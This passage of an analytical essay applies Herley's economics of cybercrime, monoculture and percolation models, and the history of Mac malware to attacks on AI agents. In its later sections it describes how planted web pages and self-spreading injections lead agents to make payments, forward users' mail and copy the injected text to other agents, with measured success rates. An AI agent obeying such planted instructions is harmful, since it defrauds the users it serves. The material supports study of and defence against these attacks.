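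Their example is a bank customer with $100 in her account and her dog's name as her password. Suppose 1% of customers use their dog's name, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. If these are independent, one customer in a million meets all three conditions, so the attacker has to investigate a million people to get $100. If 100 criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each makes $1 on average.

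Competition of this kind is worst when an attack always works on certain people, because every attacker who tries it ends up with the same victims. Florêncio and Herley give several other reasons why an attack that works may never become common. The average victim may be worth too little, the bank may catch most of the fraud, or criminals may have an easier option. For example, researchers found a way to use a stolen European bank card without its PIN, but thieves had little need for it while European shops accepted American cards that had no PIN.

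Fixed costs also prevent a criminal from starting small. Florêncio and Herley note that someone who can spam 350 million people for $100 can't reach 3.5 million for $1. Cashing out may also limit the whole business, however many accounts the criminal can enter. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016), Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit *money mules*, who receive a stolen transfer and forward the money by an irreversible method, often without knowing that it is stolen. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) concludes that the money stolen is really the mule's, and that recruiting mules is harder than stealing passwords. Other ways of making money from a break-in paid badly. For example, Herley reports that infected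 computers in developed countries sold for only $100 to $180 per thousand.

### Density and planted instructions

A planted web page is like spam in Herley's model, because an extra reader costs the attacker almost nothing. Low density reduces the attacker's income only in proportion, so if half as many agents are exploitable, he needs twice as many readers to earn the same amount. The losses in the table are much steeper because false positives cost money there, which they don't here.

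The attack can still fail if it costs too much to start, reaches too few agents, or brings in money the attacker can't keep. Suppose an attacker spends $3,000 on finding wording that works and getting a page in front of agents, and makes $30 from every payment he keeps. He needs 100 such payments to break even. If one visiting agent in 10,000 pays, the page needs a million agent visits, which is difficult for a page nobody has a reason to look up. If banks or card companies reverse nine payments in ten, it needs ten million. Cryptocurrency avoids that problem, which may be why the fake documentation page that Zscaler found asked for it. A page with this many visits would also be hard to hide. Herley points out that attacks that reach millions of people alert defenders and attract competitors.

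Density matters again when the attacker has to deal with each success by hand. Suppose a planted instruction tells agents to forward their users' mail, and 10,000 mailboxes arrive. Somebody has to read them to find anything worth selling or using for blackmail. If reading each mailbox takes $20 of labour and one in 500 yields a net gain of $2,000, the attacker gains $40,000 from 20 good mailboxes and loses almost $200,000 on the rest. The relevant density is the fraction of good mailboxes among those that arrived, because agents that ignored the instruction cost him nothing. He can improve it by planting the text where promising victims are likely to look, much as scammers use the Nigerian story to select gullible ones. For instance, a documentation page for paid software would mostly attract agents that write code, and some of them may be able to buy things.

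Defenders can lower the density of real victims by adding false targets. Herley suggested creating bank accounts that only waste criminals' time. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) applies a similar idea to attackers who use AI, and argues for judging decoys by how much they cost the attacker compared with the defender. Its proposed decoys save each intruder's progress so that he can continue where he left off. They cost about 63% less to run than decoys that relied on a language model for everything. Decoy agents that forwarded worthless mailboxes would hurt the attacker in the last example, but would do little to one who waited for payments.

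### Using language models to do the work

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will change which attacks are worthwhile. They start from the fixed cost of finding a flaw and building an attack, which the profits from all the victims have to cover. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals leave the smaller program alone. They also use generic methods such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, because studying each victim would take too long. Language models could reduce both the fixed cost of attacking rare software and the cost of tailoring an attack to each victim, for example by reading 10,000 mailboxes for an attacker who has access to them.

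To test the first possibility, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. To recover that cost, an attacker would have to make more than 9 cents from every user of an extension with such a flaw, before paying anyone to check the reports and build an attack. The researchers thought this was not yet worthwhile, since companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of a similar type of flaw.

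Victims' private data gave more mixed results. The researchers used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Conventional scanning software cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its reports correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct, but cost between $60 and $100. The researchers calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. They also had a more capable model read each employee's correspondence and describe the people the employee was writing to. It discovered that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Reading everything this way would cost several thousand dollars, or about $20 or more per employee, which is no cheaper than the human reader in the mailbox example. One such secret among 150 people is a density of 0.7%, so at $20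 a mailbox and $2,000 a victim, the attack would not quite break even.

However, models of a given ability have been getting cheaper quickly. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was better at spotting passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. If the cost of reading a mailbox fell from $20 to 20 cents, the break-even density for a $2,000 victim would fall from about 1% to 0.01%. The attacker with 10,000 mailboxes would then make about $38,000 instead of losing $160,000. Very low densities would still be a problem for automated attacks. When the researchers searched a million images from the web, at about a cent each, they found 12 that contained real financial information, so each one cost more than $800 to find.

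Other tests looked at what an attacker could do after breaking in. The researchers told a model to add password-stealing code to five different kinds of web server. The same instructions worked on all five, although the model failed to restart one. In another test, a model made 11 clicks and filled in seven form fields to send $500 through a bank's website, at a cost of $3. The real bank would have asked the customer to confirm a transfer to a new recipient, so this test showed that a model could operate the website, but not that a thief could get the money out.

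### What has changed since

The cost of finding flaws in little-known software seems to have fallen. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested a system that looks for flaws in ready-made components for JavaScript programs and writes working attacks on them. The model cost about 9 cents per component, compared with $1.35 per browser extension in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the tests used different software, but the later system also wrote the attacks, which Carlini and colleagues had found their model could not yet do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attempts this cheap can pay even if few succeed, because criminals care about their total profit from many different victims. This is close to Herley's case in which failures cost nothing.

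*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) disputes the simplest version of the argument, pointing out that cheap reports of possible flaws don't bring the price of a complete, reliable attack down to the cost of running a model. Records of actual attacks give this view some support. According to the review *SoK* (2026), the number of publicly recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the median time from the recording of a flaw to the first listed attack on it did not change noticeably. Attackers have used AI agents in confirmed incidents, but the review found no source attributing a measurable share of break-ins to those agents.

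Criminals may be slow to adopt new tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground forums, found considerable scepticism about AI. It also cites an earlier analysis of 160 discussions that found very little successful use of AI products made specially for criminals. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divided the fraud business on the forum Dread into six stages. Most of the discussion of AI concerned capability, one of the early stages. In the later stages of execution and extraction, only 8 of more than 1,000 events were related to AI, and the first of these appeared at least 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

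Criminals' forum discussions are an imperfect guide to what they do, but this pattern suggests that AI has so far helped them more with preparing frauds than with collecting the money. If so, an attacker who used AI to write a separate injection for each kind of agent could reach more victims without being able to collect money from any more of them. He would still need mules, or victims whose agents can make irreversible payments.

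## Models of spread through a uniform population

Herley's attacker has to reach every victim himself. An attacker who uses a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, only has to infect one computer, because each infected computer goes on to attack others. The number of infections may reach millions, depending on how similar the computers are and which of them can reach each other.

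### The monoculture report

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Windows had become so common that a single flaw could disable much of a country's infrastructure. They cited estimates of its market share that ranged from 94% to more than 97%. They called this dominance a *monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

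Geer and colleagues reasoned that an attack can endanger a whole society if it hits something unique and essential, such as air traffic control, or if it cascades from one computer to the next. A country can assign experts to protect its few unique systems, but not every home and office computer, and most owners of those computers know little about security. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw as the ones they replace. That leaves diversity as the main protection, just as farmers grow more than one crop to limit their risk. As examples, they pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms that "did not have to guess much about the target computers" because nearly all of them had the same flaws. The flaw that Slammer used had been known, and Microsoft's fix available, for six months when the worm appeared.

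Geer and his coauthors proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that customers could switch products more easily. A trade group critical of Microsoft published the report. Geer, whose employer did business with Microsoft, lost his job the day after it came out.

The proposed cap would have done more to limit the damage from an outbreak than to prevent one. Each copy of the introduction's imaginary worm tries ten machines, so on a platform with 95% of machines, each copy produces 9.5 more. At 50% it produces five, so the worm still spreads rapidly, although half the machines are safe from it. The outbreak dies out only if the platform's share is below 10%. The spread threshold for such a worm is one divided by the number of machines each copy tries. A worm whose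 copies each tried a thousand machines could spread on a platform with just over 0.1% of all machines.

A worm may need very little market share to affect the whole internet. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports that Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, cited the Slammer worm in a debate with Geer. Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic measurably affected the whole network. Charney concluded that diversity would require millions of operating systems instead of two. The Witty worm of 2004 likewise spread among a small group of users. In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, from the same debate, Geer (2004) defined a monoculture as passing "a critical threshold of common vulnerability", and said people might recognise the threshold only after passing it.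 He gave no figure, and no single figure would be right for every worm, because the threshold depends on how many machines each copy can try to infect.

### Popularity, cost and real variety

*Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003) reports analyst Michael Gartenberg's reply that any popular operating system would attract virus writers. Gartenberg noted that 16 of the 29 security advisories a leading emergency response team issued in the previous year involved Linux or other open-source products. He added that Mac users regularly got viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. Geer agreed that an all-Linux world would be just as bad.

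Gartenberg's reply doesn't answer the argument about cascades, because uniformity determines how far each attack can spread even if popularity determines how many attacks criminals write for a platform. If three systems each had a third of the market, criminals might write as many attacks as before, but an attack on one system's flaw could reach only a third of computers.

His objection is stronger when applied to a single company. A company that uses three systems has to maintain and defend all of them, while an intruder may need a flaw in only one. Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, later accepted this point. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he writes that a network is mostly as secure as its weakest part, and that one system set up by experts is much safer than two set up by people who know less.

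Schneier also accepted an objection from Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, that computers running Windows are less alike than potatoes of one variety, because they have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. He notes that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Geer had replied in 2004 that a monoculture doesn't require identical machines, only enough with the same vulnerability. These points can both be true, because a worm's spread depends on the fraction of machines on which its attack works, and Windows' market share only sets an upper limit on that fraction.

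Diversity also costs money. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith points out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though one design fault could then ground the whole fleet. Continental Airlines made the same choice about computers. It considered diversifying after Slammer disrupted its operations, but found that it would have to pay for specialists in each system, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in Communications of the ACM, describes the result as a tragedy of the commons. The internet would be safer with more variety, but each organisation has reasons to choose what everyone else uses.

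Organisations also had too few operating systems to choose from. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from a flaw in one of them, but thought finding more than three unrelated systems would be nearly impossible.

### Variation inside one product

Software companies can get around this shortage by making copies of the same product differ. Many worms used a *buffer overflow*, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites nearby memory and can make the program run the attacker's code. For this to work, the attacker usually has to know where certain things are in memory. If every copy of Windows arranges its memory the same way, one set of addresses works on all of them.

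In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would arrange key areas of memory at random. eWeek reported that this would block most of the buffer overflow tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks. Geer called the change "total vindication". It supported his argument about uniformity, but it also meant that a company could get much of the benefit of diversity while still buying only Windows.

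Randomising memory can greatly raise the spread threshold. Suppose that memory can have any of 256 arrangements, and that an attack works on only one. On a platform with 95% of machines, a worm that tries ten machines would produce fewer than 0.04 new copies on average, instead of 9.5. It would have to try about 270 machines to keep spreading. However, randomising memory doesn't protect against a flaw in a shared communication standard, because every system has to follow the standard in the same way.

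Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, studied this trade-off for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Their workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks according to what they exploit:

- *Configuration attacks* exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one careful setup for everybody.
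- *Technology attacks* exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because one attack works everywhere.
- *Trust attacks* exploit the trust that one machine places in another. Variety can make these worse, because the attacker can break into whichever machine is weakest and use it to reach the rest.

The report recommended that the Air Force go ahead with a single system, move quickly to Vista and add more random variation. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, reached a similar conclusion and wrote that the usual warning about monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads".

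Their advice depends on how common each type of attack is. The workshop's experts believed that configuration attacks were the most common but had no data to confirm it. They also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the Air Force had fixed its configurations. Random variation would then provide only partial protection, because it doesn't always work and often turns a break-in into a crash, which could be almost as bad for a military computer during combat.

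### Islands in a phone network

Unlike the imaginary worm, which can try any machine, a virus that spreads through people's phone books can reach only their contacts. Whether it can spread far depends on how well the phones it can infect are connected. *Percolation theory*, a branch of physics and mathematics, studies this kind of problem: when a network stays connected after some of its parts are removed. Here, the removed parts are the phones the virus can't infect.

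Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, simulated the spread of such viruses using a provider's billing records, which showed customers' calling patterns and the nearest phone tower each time they used their phones. A simulated virus that spread by multimedia message waited two minutes after infecting a phone, then sent itself to everyone in the owner's phone book. The researchers approximated the phone book with the numbers the owner had been in contact with during one month. Only phones with the same operating system as the infected phone could catch the virus.

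Wang and colleagues found a threshold when an operating system ran on 9.5% of all phones. Below it, the users who could infect one another formed many small, separate groups. A virus could infect everyone in its own group but never reach another. Above the threshold, one group became much larger than the others, and a virus that started there could infect all of it within hours. They illustrated this with a small part of the network, giving one operating system to 75% of the users and a second to the other 25%. The largest connected group contained 80% of the first system's users but only 6% of the second's.

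The threshold has the same explanation as the worm's. In a network with randomly arranged links, a virus keeps spreading if each newly infected phone infects more than one other on average. A threshold of 9.5% therefore corresponds to about 10.5 further contacts for each phone the virus reaches. Unlike the worm, which runs out of time, the phone virus stops spreading because it runs out of phones to infect.

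Symbian, the most popular smartphone system, ran on 64.3% of smartphones when Wang and colleagues wrote. But smartphones made up less than 5% of all phones, so Symbian's share of all phones was about 3%. The lower figure is the relevant one because people's phone books also contained the numbers of friends with ordinary phones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the fragmented network was the main reason there had been no major outbreak, and that one could become possible as smartphones became more common.

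A virus that spread by Bluetooth had no such threshold. It could infect any suitable phone within ten metres, and because people move around, it would eventually reach all of them. At a 30% market share, it infected 85% of suitable phones in a few hours and 99.8% within a week. At 1%, infecting them all took months. A tenfold fall in share made the virus take about four times as long. CommWarrior, a real virus released in 2005, could spread by both message and Bluetooth. Wang and colleagues found that above the threshold, such a hybrid would quickly infect the largest group by message and then reach the isolated groups by Bluetooth. Below the threshold, it would spread almost as slowly as a pure Bluetooth virus.

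The 9.5% threshold is specific to this network. Real phone books may contain many people whom the owner doesn't contact in a given month, and more contacts would lower the threshold. It would also be lower if friends tended to buy the same kind of phone, because a virus could then reach more suitable phones from each victim than the overall market share suggests. But the simulation assumed that every suitable phone that received the virus became infected. If only a quarter of recipients opened the message, the threshold would rise to 38%.

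### The Chinese outbreak of 2010

In 2010 malware infected more than a million phones in China. Albert-László Barabási, a co-author of the phone study, called it "exactly the type of thing that we described", according to News@Northeastern's *Northeastern researchers made the call on “zombie virus”* (2010). He said the malware ran on Symbian, which preliminary data put at 6.4% of the market. The article treated that share as close enough to the predicted figure to set off an outbreak.

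This is weak support, because the model predicts no major outbreak below the threshold, and 6.4% is only about two-thirds of 9.5%. At that share, each infected phone would infect about 0.67 others, and a chain starting from one phone would end after about three phones on average. Infecting a million phones would take more than 300,000 chains. The true threshold for Chinese phones may have been lower than 6.4%, since doubling the contacts per phone would reduce it to about 4.8%. But then we couldn't use the outbreak to judge whether 9.5% was correct.

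The malware also spread differently from the virus in the simulation. It was hidden in a fake antivirus app, according to Shanghai Daily's *Hackers take control of 1 million mobile phones*. Once installed, it sent details of the phone's SIM card to hackers, who controlled the phone remotely and made it text links to the owner's contacts. The contacts had to click a link for their phones to become infected. Virus Bulletin's *More than 1 million Chinese phones infected with malware* (2010) adds that most of the links were advertisements and only some led to the malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over a million mobile phones hit by virus in China* describes a central server that the hackers operated from.

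Each person who installed the fake app without a friend's link could start a new chain, so the malware could reach a million phones without passing the spread threshold. The news reports don't give the number of victims who installed it this way or the number who clicked on a friend's link. The operating system was also uncertain at first. eWeek's *Mobile Malware Targets Chinese Users* noted that the reports didn't identify the affected phones, although one compared the malware to a known Symbian program.

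The hackers could make money even if the malware stopped spreading, because advertisers paid for clicks. The messages cost the phones' owners about $300,000 a day. The case is better evidence that criminals could profit from infected phones in 2010 than that Symbian had reached a tipping point.

### Agents that pass instructions on

An injected AI agent resembles an infected phone only if it passes the injected text to other agents, for example in an email, a shared file or a post that they read. If it only carries out some other instruction in the text, such as making a payment, the injection does not spread from that agent.

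A chain of injections keeps going only if each injected agent leads, on average, more than one other agent to become injected and pass the text on. If ten agents read what each injected agent writes, more than 10% of them have to do this. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, estimated from published injection rates that a channel with ten readers would be enough, even if the readers used the AI model that had best resisted injection in one set of tests. But an agent can obey an injection without passing it on, so a real outbreak might need more readers.

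Researchers have shown that such chains are possible in controlled settings. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues demonstrated text that copied itself between email assistants. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading injections on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents that had more than 40,000 active copies. Across 2,250 trials with five AI models, 63% of attacks took hold, ran and spread, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each injected agent would meet five others per round. Each would then infect between 2 and 4.2 others per round, which makes an outbreak likely with any of the models.

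That result depends heavily on the assumption about contacts. Suppose only some agents run the vulnerable platform. With a 63% success rate and a single round of five contacts, an attack would spread only if the platform's share of agents exceeded a threshold of about 32%. But Zhang and colleagues assumed that owners clean up only 5% of injected agents per round, so an agent stays injected for about 20 rounds. If it met five new agents each round, it would have 100 contacts, and the threshold would fall to about 1.6%. If it always met the same five, the extra rounds would add no new contacts. A real network of agents might therefore break into islands, as the phone network did, and nobody can calculate its threshold without knowing which agents exchange text with each other.

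*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It simulated people who each had a separate assistant with a private memory and who exchanged only ordinary files. In groups of 3 to 12 assistants, an injection that began in one file reached an average of 38% to 98% of them, depending on the AI model. In simulations with 30 assistants and three infected files at the start, it reached 60% to 100%.

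The main limit on spread was how often assistants read an infected file. Assistants that read one adopted the attacker's goal between 69% and 100% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of the files that uninjected assistants read were infected. Spread was also uneven in the larger simulations. About half of the injected assistants passed the text to nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers long after an assistant had written it and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its group. Resetting an assistant's memory would therefore not end an outbreak while infected files remained in use.

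By design, every assistant in a group used the same model, and the researchers prepared the attack separately for each model. They needed 4,002 test runs to develop an attack that spread well enough on one model, and they stopped work on another after 571 runs because of the cost. The results show how far an injection can travel among similar agents once an attacker has paid the fixed cost of developing it, but not what would happen in a mixed population.

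Agents may be less divided by platform than phones were. A Symbian program can't run on another operating system, but the same sentence might work on several kinds of agent, to the extent that their AI models respond alike. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports an attack that spread between different agent platforms without human help. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt their attack before it worked on a second platform, where 57% of attempts succeeded. One attack may therefore be able to reach a larger share of agents than any one product holds, but it is unlikely to reach every agent.

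Owners can also stop an attack from spreading by isolating their agents from the rest of the computer. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own option for doing this stopped their attack completely, although none of the deployments they examined had the necessary controls switched on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a case outside the laboratory, in which 506 posts containing injections appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. We can't tell from this count whether any agent passed the instructions on. OpenAI has also reported that self-copying injections emerged while it was training its models against attack, but it observed no effects outside simulated tools.

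### Why a planted page needs no chain

A planted web page can reach agents that have no connection with each other. Each agent reads the attacker's text directly from the page, so the attack doesn't have to pass from one agent to another. The attacker's income is therefore proportional to the share of agents on which the text works, with no spread threshold below which it suddenly stops. He still has to reach his break-even number.

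Passing the text on could still make this business more profitable. If each agent that obeys causes an average of 0.5 more agents to obey, the total victims double, and the attacker needs half as many visits to the page. If each causes 0.9 more, the total rises tenfold. Both chains are below the spread threshold and eventually die out, but either could turn a loss into a profit if the additional agents had the authority to pay.

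## The Mac record tested against the threshold

If criminals turned to the Mac at a market share of about 16%, Mac malware should have stayed rare below that figure and become common soon after Apple passed it. There is a long record to test this prediction against, because the Mac dates from 1984 and its market share has shrunk and recovered since.

### Viruses on the classic Mac

Until 2001, Macs ran an operating system now known as classic Mac OS. The Eclectic Light Company's *Macs had malware long before Mac OS X* (2024) dates the first variant of the nVIR virus to 1987, three years after the first Mac. According to Graham Cluley's *History of Mac malware*, the virus spread mainly by floppy disk, and its source code later became public, which led to many variants. *Viruses and the Macintosh* (Harley, 2000) reports around 40 Mac-specific viruses and related threats. Critics of the popularity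 explanation cite these viruses because they appeared on a platform with a modest market share.

However, the virus writers don't seem to have been after money. Many of the viruses on Harley's list did no deliberate damage. One displayed a message of peace and deleted itself, and versions of nVIR beeped or spoke the words "Don't panic". A virus writer who wants attention has no profits to compare, so the switching threshold and the break-even number don't apply. The virus only has to pass the spread threshold, which was probably easy on the Mac because Mac owners had good reason to swap disks with each other. If Macs are a tenth of all computers, but four out of five disks that a Mac owner lends go to other Mac owners, the share that affects the virus's spread is 80%. The Eclectic Light Company recalls a Mac design magazine that accidentally distributed malware on its cover disk, which must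 have gone almost entirely to people with Macs.

The Mac also had far fewer viruses than DOS, the system that most PCs then ran. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) reported in *Computer Viruses* that thousands existed for DOS. Even if there were only 2,000, the Mac's 40 would be about 2% of the combined total, well below Apple's double-digit market share in the early 1990s. This gives the popularity explanation some support, even for hobbyist virus writers. But the number of different viruses is a poor guide to the number of infections. White and colleagues, who monitored several hundred thousand PCs for IBM, had seen fewer than 10% of the DOS viruses in real incidents.

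By 2000 native Mac viruses were rare, and Harley considered macro viruses the main problem. Macro viruses infect Microsoft Word and Excel documents and can spread to any computer that runs a suitable version of those programs. A macro virus's platform is Word, so the Mac's small share of computers did not protect Mac owners.

Apple's shrinking share may not explain the decline of the native viruses, because viruses also die out when technology changes. One Mac virus, CDEF, could not spread under version 7 of the operating system. White and colleagues observed something similar on PCs. Viruses that infected program files fell from around half of all incidents to little more than a tenth, although PCs had not become less popular. They attributed the fall to the adoption of Windows 3, which often wouldn't start on a PC with such a virus, forcing the owner to remove it.

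### The quiet years of Mac OS X

Apple released Mac OS X in 2001, and for ten years it had very little malware. One exception was Renepo, a *Trojan* (a malicious program disguised as something harmless). It attracted enough publicity in 2004 that Apple added protection to the next version. Fortune's *Why are there no Mac viruses?* (2009) counted hundreds or thousands of Windows viruses, a handful for the last version of classic Mac OS and none for Mac OS X. The count excluded Trojans because it covered only code that attaches itself to a program or file and spreads from one Mac to another in everyday use.

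People kept predicting that attacks on Macs would soon increase. Gruber collected these predictions in a post called "Wolf!". TUAW notes that they went back to 2004, and ends with a reader's comment that in the fable, a wolf does eventually come. SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story* observes that the antivirus companies had been wrong since at least 2005 and that they sold the protection against the attacks they predicted. The failed predictions are evidence against the idea that attacks increase in step with market share, because the Mac's share had grown considerably without many attacks. They are weaker evidence against a threshold that Apple had not yet reached. A prediction that specifies neither a date nor a market share can't be tested.

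Better engineering does not convincingly explain why Macs saw few attacks in those years. Savage told Scientific American that Mac OS X had consistently been behind Windows in adopting security features that became standard. In 2007 the Month of Apple Bugs showed that the system was "full of exploitable flaws", according to Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation*. Charlie Miller, a researcher who specialised in breaking into Apple's systems, called the Mac "safer, but less secure". He compared it to an unlocked farmhouse in the country, and Windows to a house with barred windows in a bad part of town.

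Macs did ask for a password before letting software change the whole system, whereas Windows users often had accounts that allowed such changes freely. In ;login:, Farrow doubts that people thought much before typing the password. Before a talk to Mac users, he once left a password box from real Mac malware on the screen for 15 minutes. The audience eventually noticed its poor English, but not that one button said "Abort" instead of the usual "Cancel".

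The Conversation adds two explanations unrelated to engineering or market share. Businesses used to be the main buyers of Macs and installed updates more reliably than home users, and many hackers disliked Microsoft. It gives no figures for either. Dislike of Microsoft might explain vandalism, but a thief has little reason to care who made the victim's computer. As theft replaced vandalism, the Mac would have lost this protection even if its market share had stayed the same.

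### MacDefender and the first crime kit

Two threats appeared in May 2011. MacDefender was a fake antivirus program that frightened people into paying for it by credit card. Weyland-Yutani BOT was a kit that let buyers build Mac malware without programming. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed the seller, who was asking $1,000 for it (KrebsOnSecurity, 2011). The kit could capture what people typed into web forms in Firefox and Chrome, but not yet in Apple's browser, Safari.

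The kit made it cheaper to switch platforms. Criminals who attacked Windows often bought add-ons that changed how a bank's website looked to the victim, so that it asked for extra details. The seller said these add-ons would also work with his kit after some reformatting. Krebs remarked that a criminal who already owned them could use the kit to get more out of his investment. Such a criminal can profit from attacking both Windows and the Mac if the Macs bring in more than the extra $1,000. In O'Donnell's model, he has to choose between them.

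O'Donnell told Computerwoche that criminals were "testing the waters". The Microsoft columnist Ed Bott wrote nine warnings about Mac malware in four weeks, according to Fortune's *Obsessed with Mac malware* (2011). In July Gruber quoted Richard Gaywood's conclusion that MacDefender had not been the start of increasingly severe attacks. If criminals had lacked only a cheap kit or a convincing trick, a wave of attacks should have followed.

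SecurityWeek compared about a hundred samples of Mac malware with 50 million for Windows. If samples were proportional to users, the Mac would have had more than two million even at a 5% share. But criminals alter their programs to get past scanners, and each altered copy can count as a new sample. Few Mac owners had a scanner, so criminals had little reason to alter Mac malware. The sample counts therefore reflect how often criminals altered their programs as well as how many attacks they made.

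### Flashback

Flashback began as a Trojan that posed as an update to Adobe's Flash Player. Later versions exploited flaws in Java, which lets the same program run on Windows, Macs and other computers. A web page could contain a small Java program that was supposed to run isolated from the rest of the computer. The flaws let it escape and install software that ran whenever the owner logged in. ;login: notes that the installation didn't require an administrator's password, so the Mac's main advantage over Windows didn't help.

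Oracle maintained Java, but Apple issued its own version for Macs. According to Securelist, Oracle fixed the flaw behind the main outbreak on February 15, 2012, criminals were exploiting it by March 10, and Apple released its fix on April 3, 48 days after Oracle. Scientific American instead dates the two fixes to January and April 12, a gap of about three months. On either account, criminals had weeks to attack Macs through a flaw that Windows users could already have patched.

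Flashback had infected 700,000 Macs at its peak, according to the Forbes article on MacSurfer, while The Conversation reported more than 650,000. Scientific American wrote that 17% of Mac users, or roughly 10 million people, had systems too old for Apple's fix. Those figures imply about 59 million Mac users in total, so Flashback infected a little over 1% of Macs.

The operators apparently made money by redirecting victims' web searches to earn advertising revenue. Their software also contained code that could have supported bank fraud, but Securelist points out that fraud would have required money mules and drawn more police attention. They chose a method that earned little from each victim but could be used on hundreds of thousands of them. The infecting websites known to Securelist targeted only Macs. That fits a gang that had switched from Windows, but nobody yet knew who the operators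 were or what they had attacked before.

### Why 11% against 16% settles little

The Forbes article put the Mac's share at 11% when Flashback struck, well short of O'Donnell's one-sixth. Taken literally, his prediction failed. But the result depends on which share and which threshold we compare:

| Estimate of Mac share | Share | Above 16.7%, the threshold at 80% detection? | Above 6.5%, the threshold at 93% detection? |
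|---|---|---|---|
| Securelist, worldwide, 2011 | just over 5% | No | No |
| Scientific American, worldwide, 2012 | about 7% | No | Yes |
| Forbes article on MacSurfer, 2012 | 11% | No | Yes |
| Pingdom's highest national figure, from TUAW, 2011 | 17.6% | Yes | Yes |

The 11% may be a figure for the United States, since Scientific American puts Apple's share there at more than 10% and its worldwide share at about 7%. The relevant figure depends on where criminals find their victims.

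Apple's delay could also have lowered the threshold for a few weeks. Suppose antivirus software stopped 80% of attacks on Windows and half of Windows users had installed Oracle's fix. An attack through this flaw would then succeed on 10% of PCs but on every Mac with Java. In O'Donnell's equation, that lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 9.1%, so Macs would have been the better target at a share of 11%. They might have stopped being the better target once Apple released its fix.

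The equation therefore fits Flashback, but with other plausible inputs it would fit an outbreak at 5% or 20% market share equally well, so a single outbreak at a disputed share can't confirm or refute it. A test would have required measuring the inputs before the outbreak and then checking how criminals divided their effort between the platforms.

### The Mac's share in 2026

The Mac still hasn't reached one-sixth of worldwide sales. The research firm IDC put it at 9.5% of computers shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Mac shipments drop 11% in Q3 as global PC market slides 20%* (Mendes, 2026). Omdia put it at 11.7% for the same quarter, according to *Apple’s Mac increases share of worldwide personal computer market to 11.7%* (MacDailyNews, 2026). *MacBook Neo Helps Apple Gain PC Market Share Despite Shipment Decline* (Levytam, 2026) reports a third estimate of 9.8%.

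Recent sales also show that the Mac's market share doesn't always follow the number of Macs sold. Apple shipped 7.1 million Macs in the last quarter of 2025, the same as a year earlier, but its share fell from 10.2% to 9.3% because other companies sold more, according to IDC's Ubrani and Bouchard (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Mac shipments were down 11% from a year earlier, but their share rose by a percentage point because the whole market had shrunk by 20.1%, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026).

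The number of Macs in use has probably grown more than their market share. Apple counted about 50 million Mac users in 2011, according to SecurityWeek. It shipped 25.6 million Macs in 2025, 9to5Mac reports. If Apple sold only 20 million a year and each one lasted five years, 100 million would be in use.

### Credential stealers for rent

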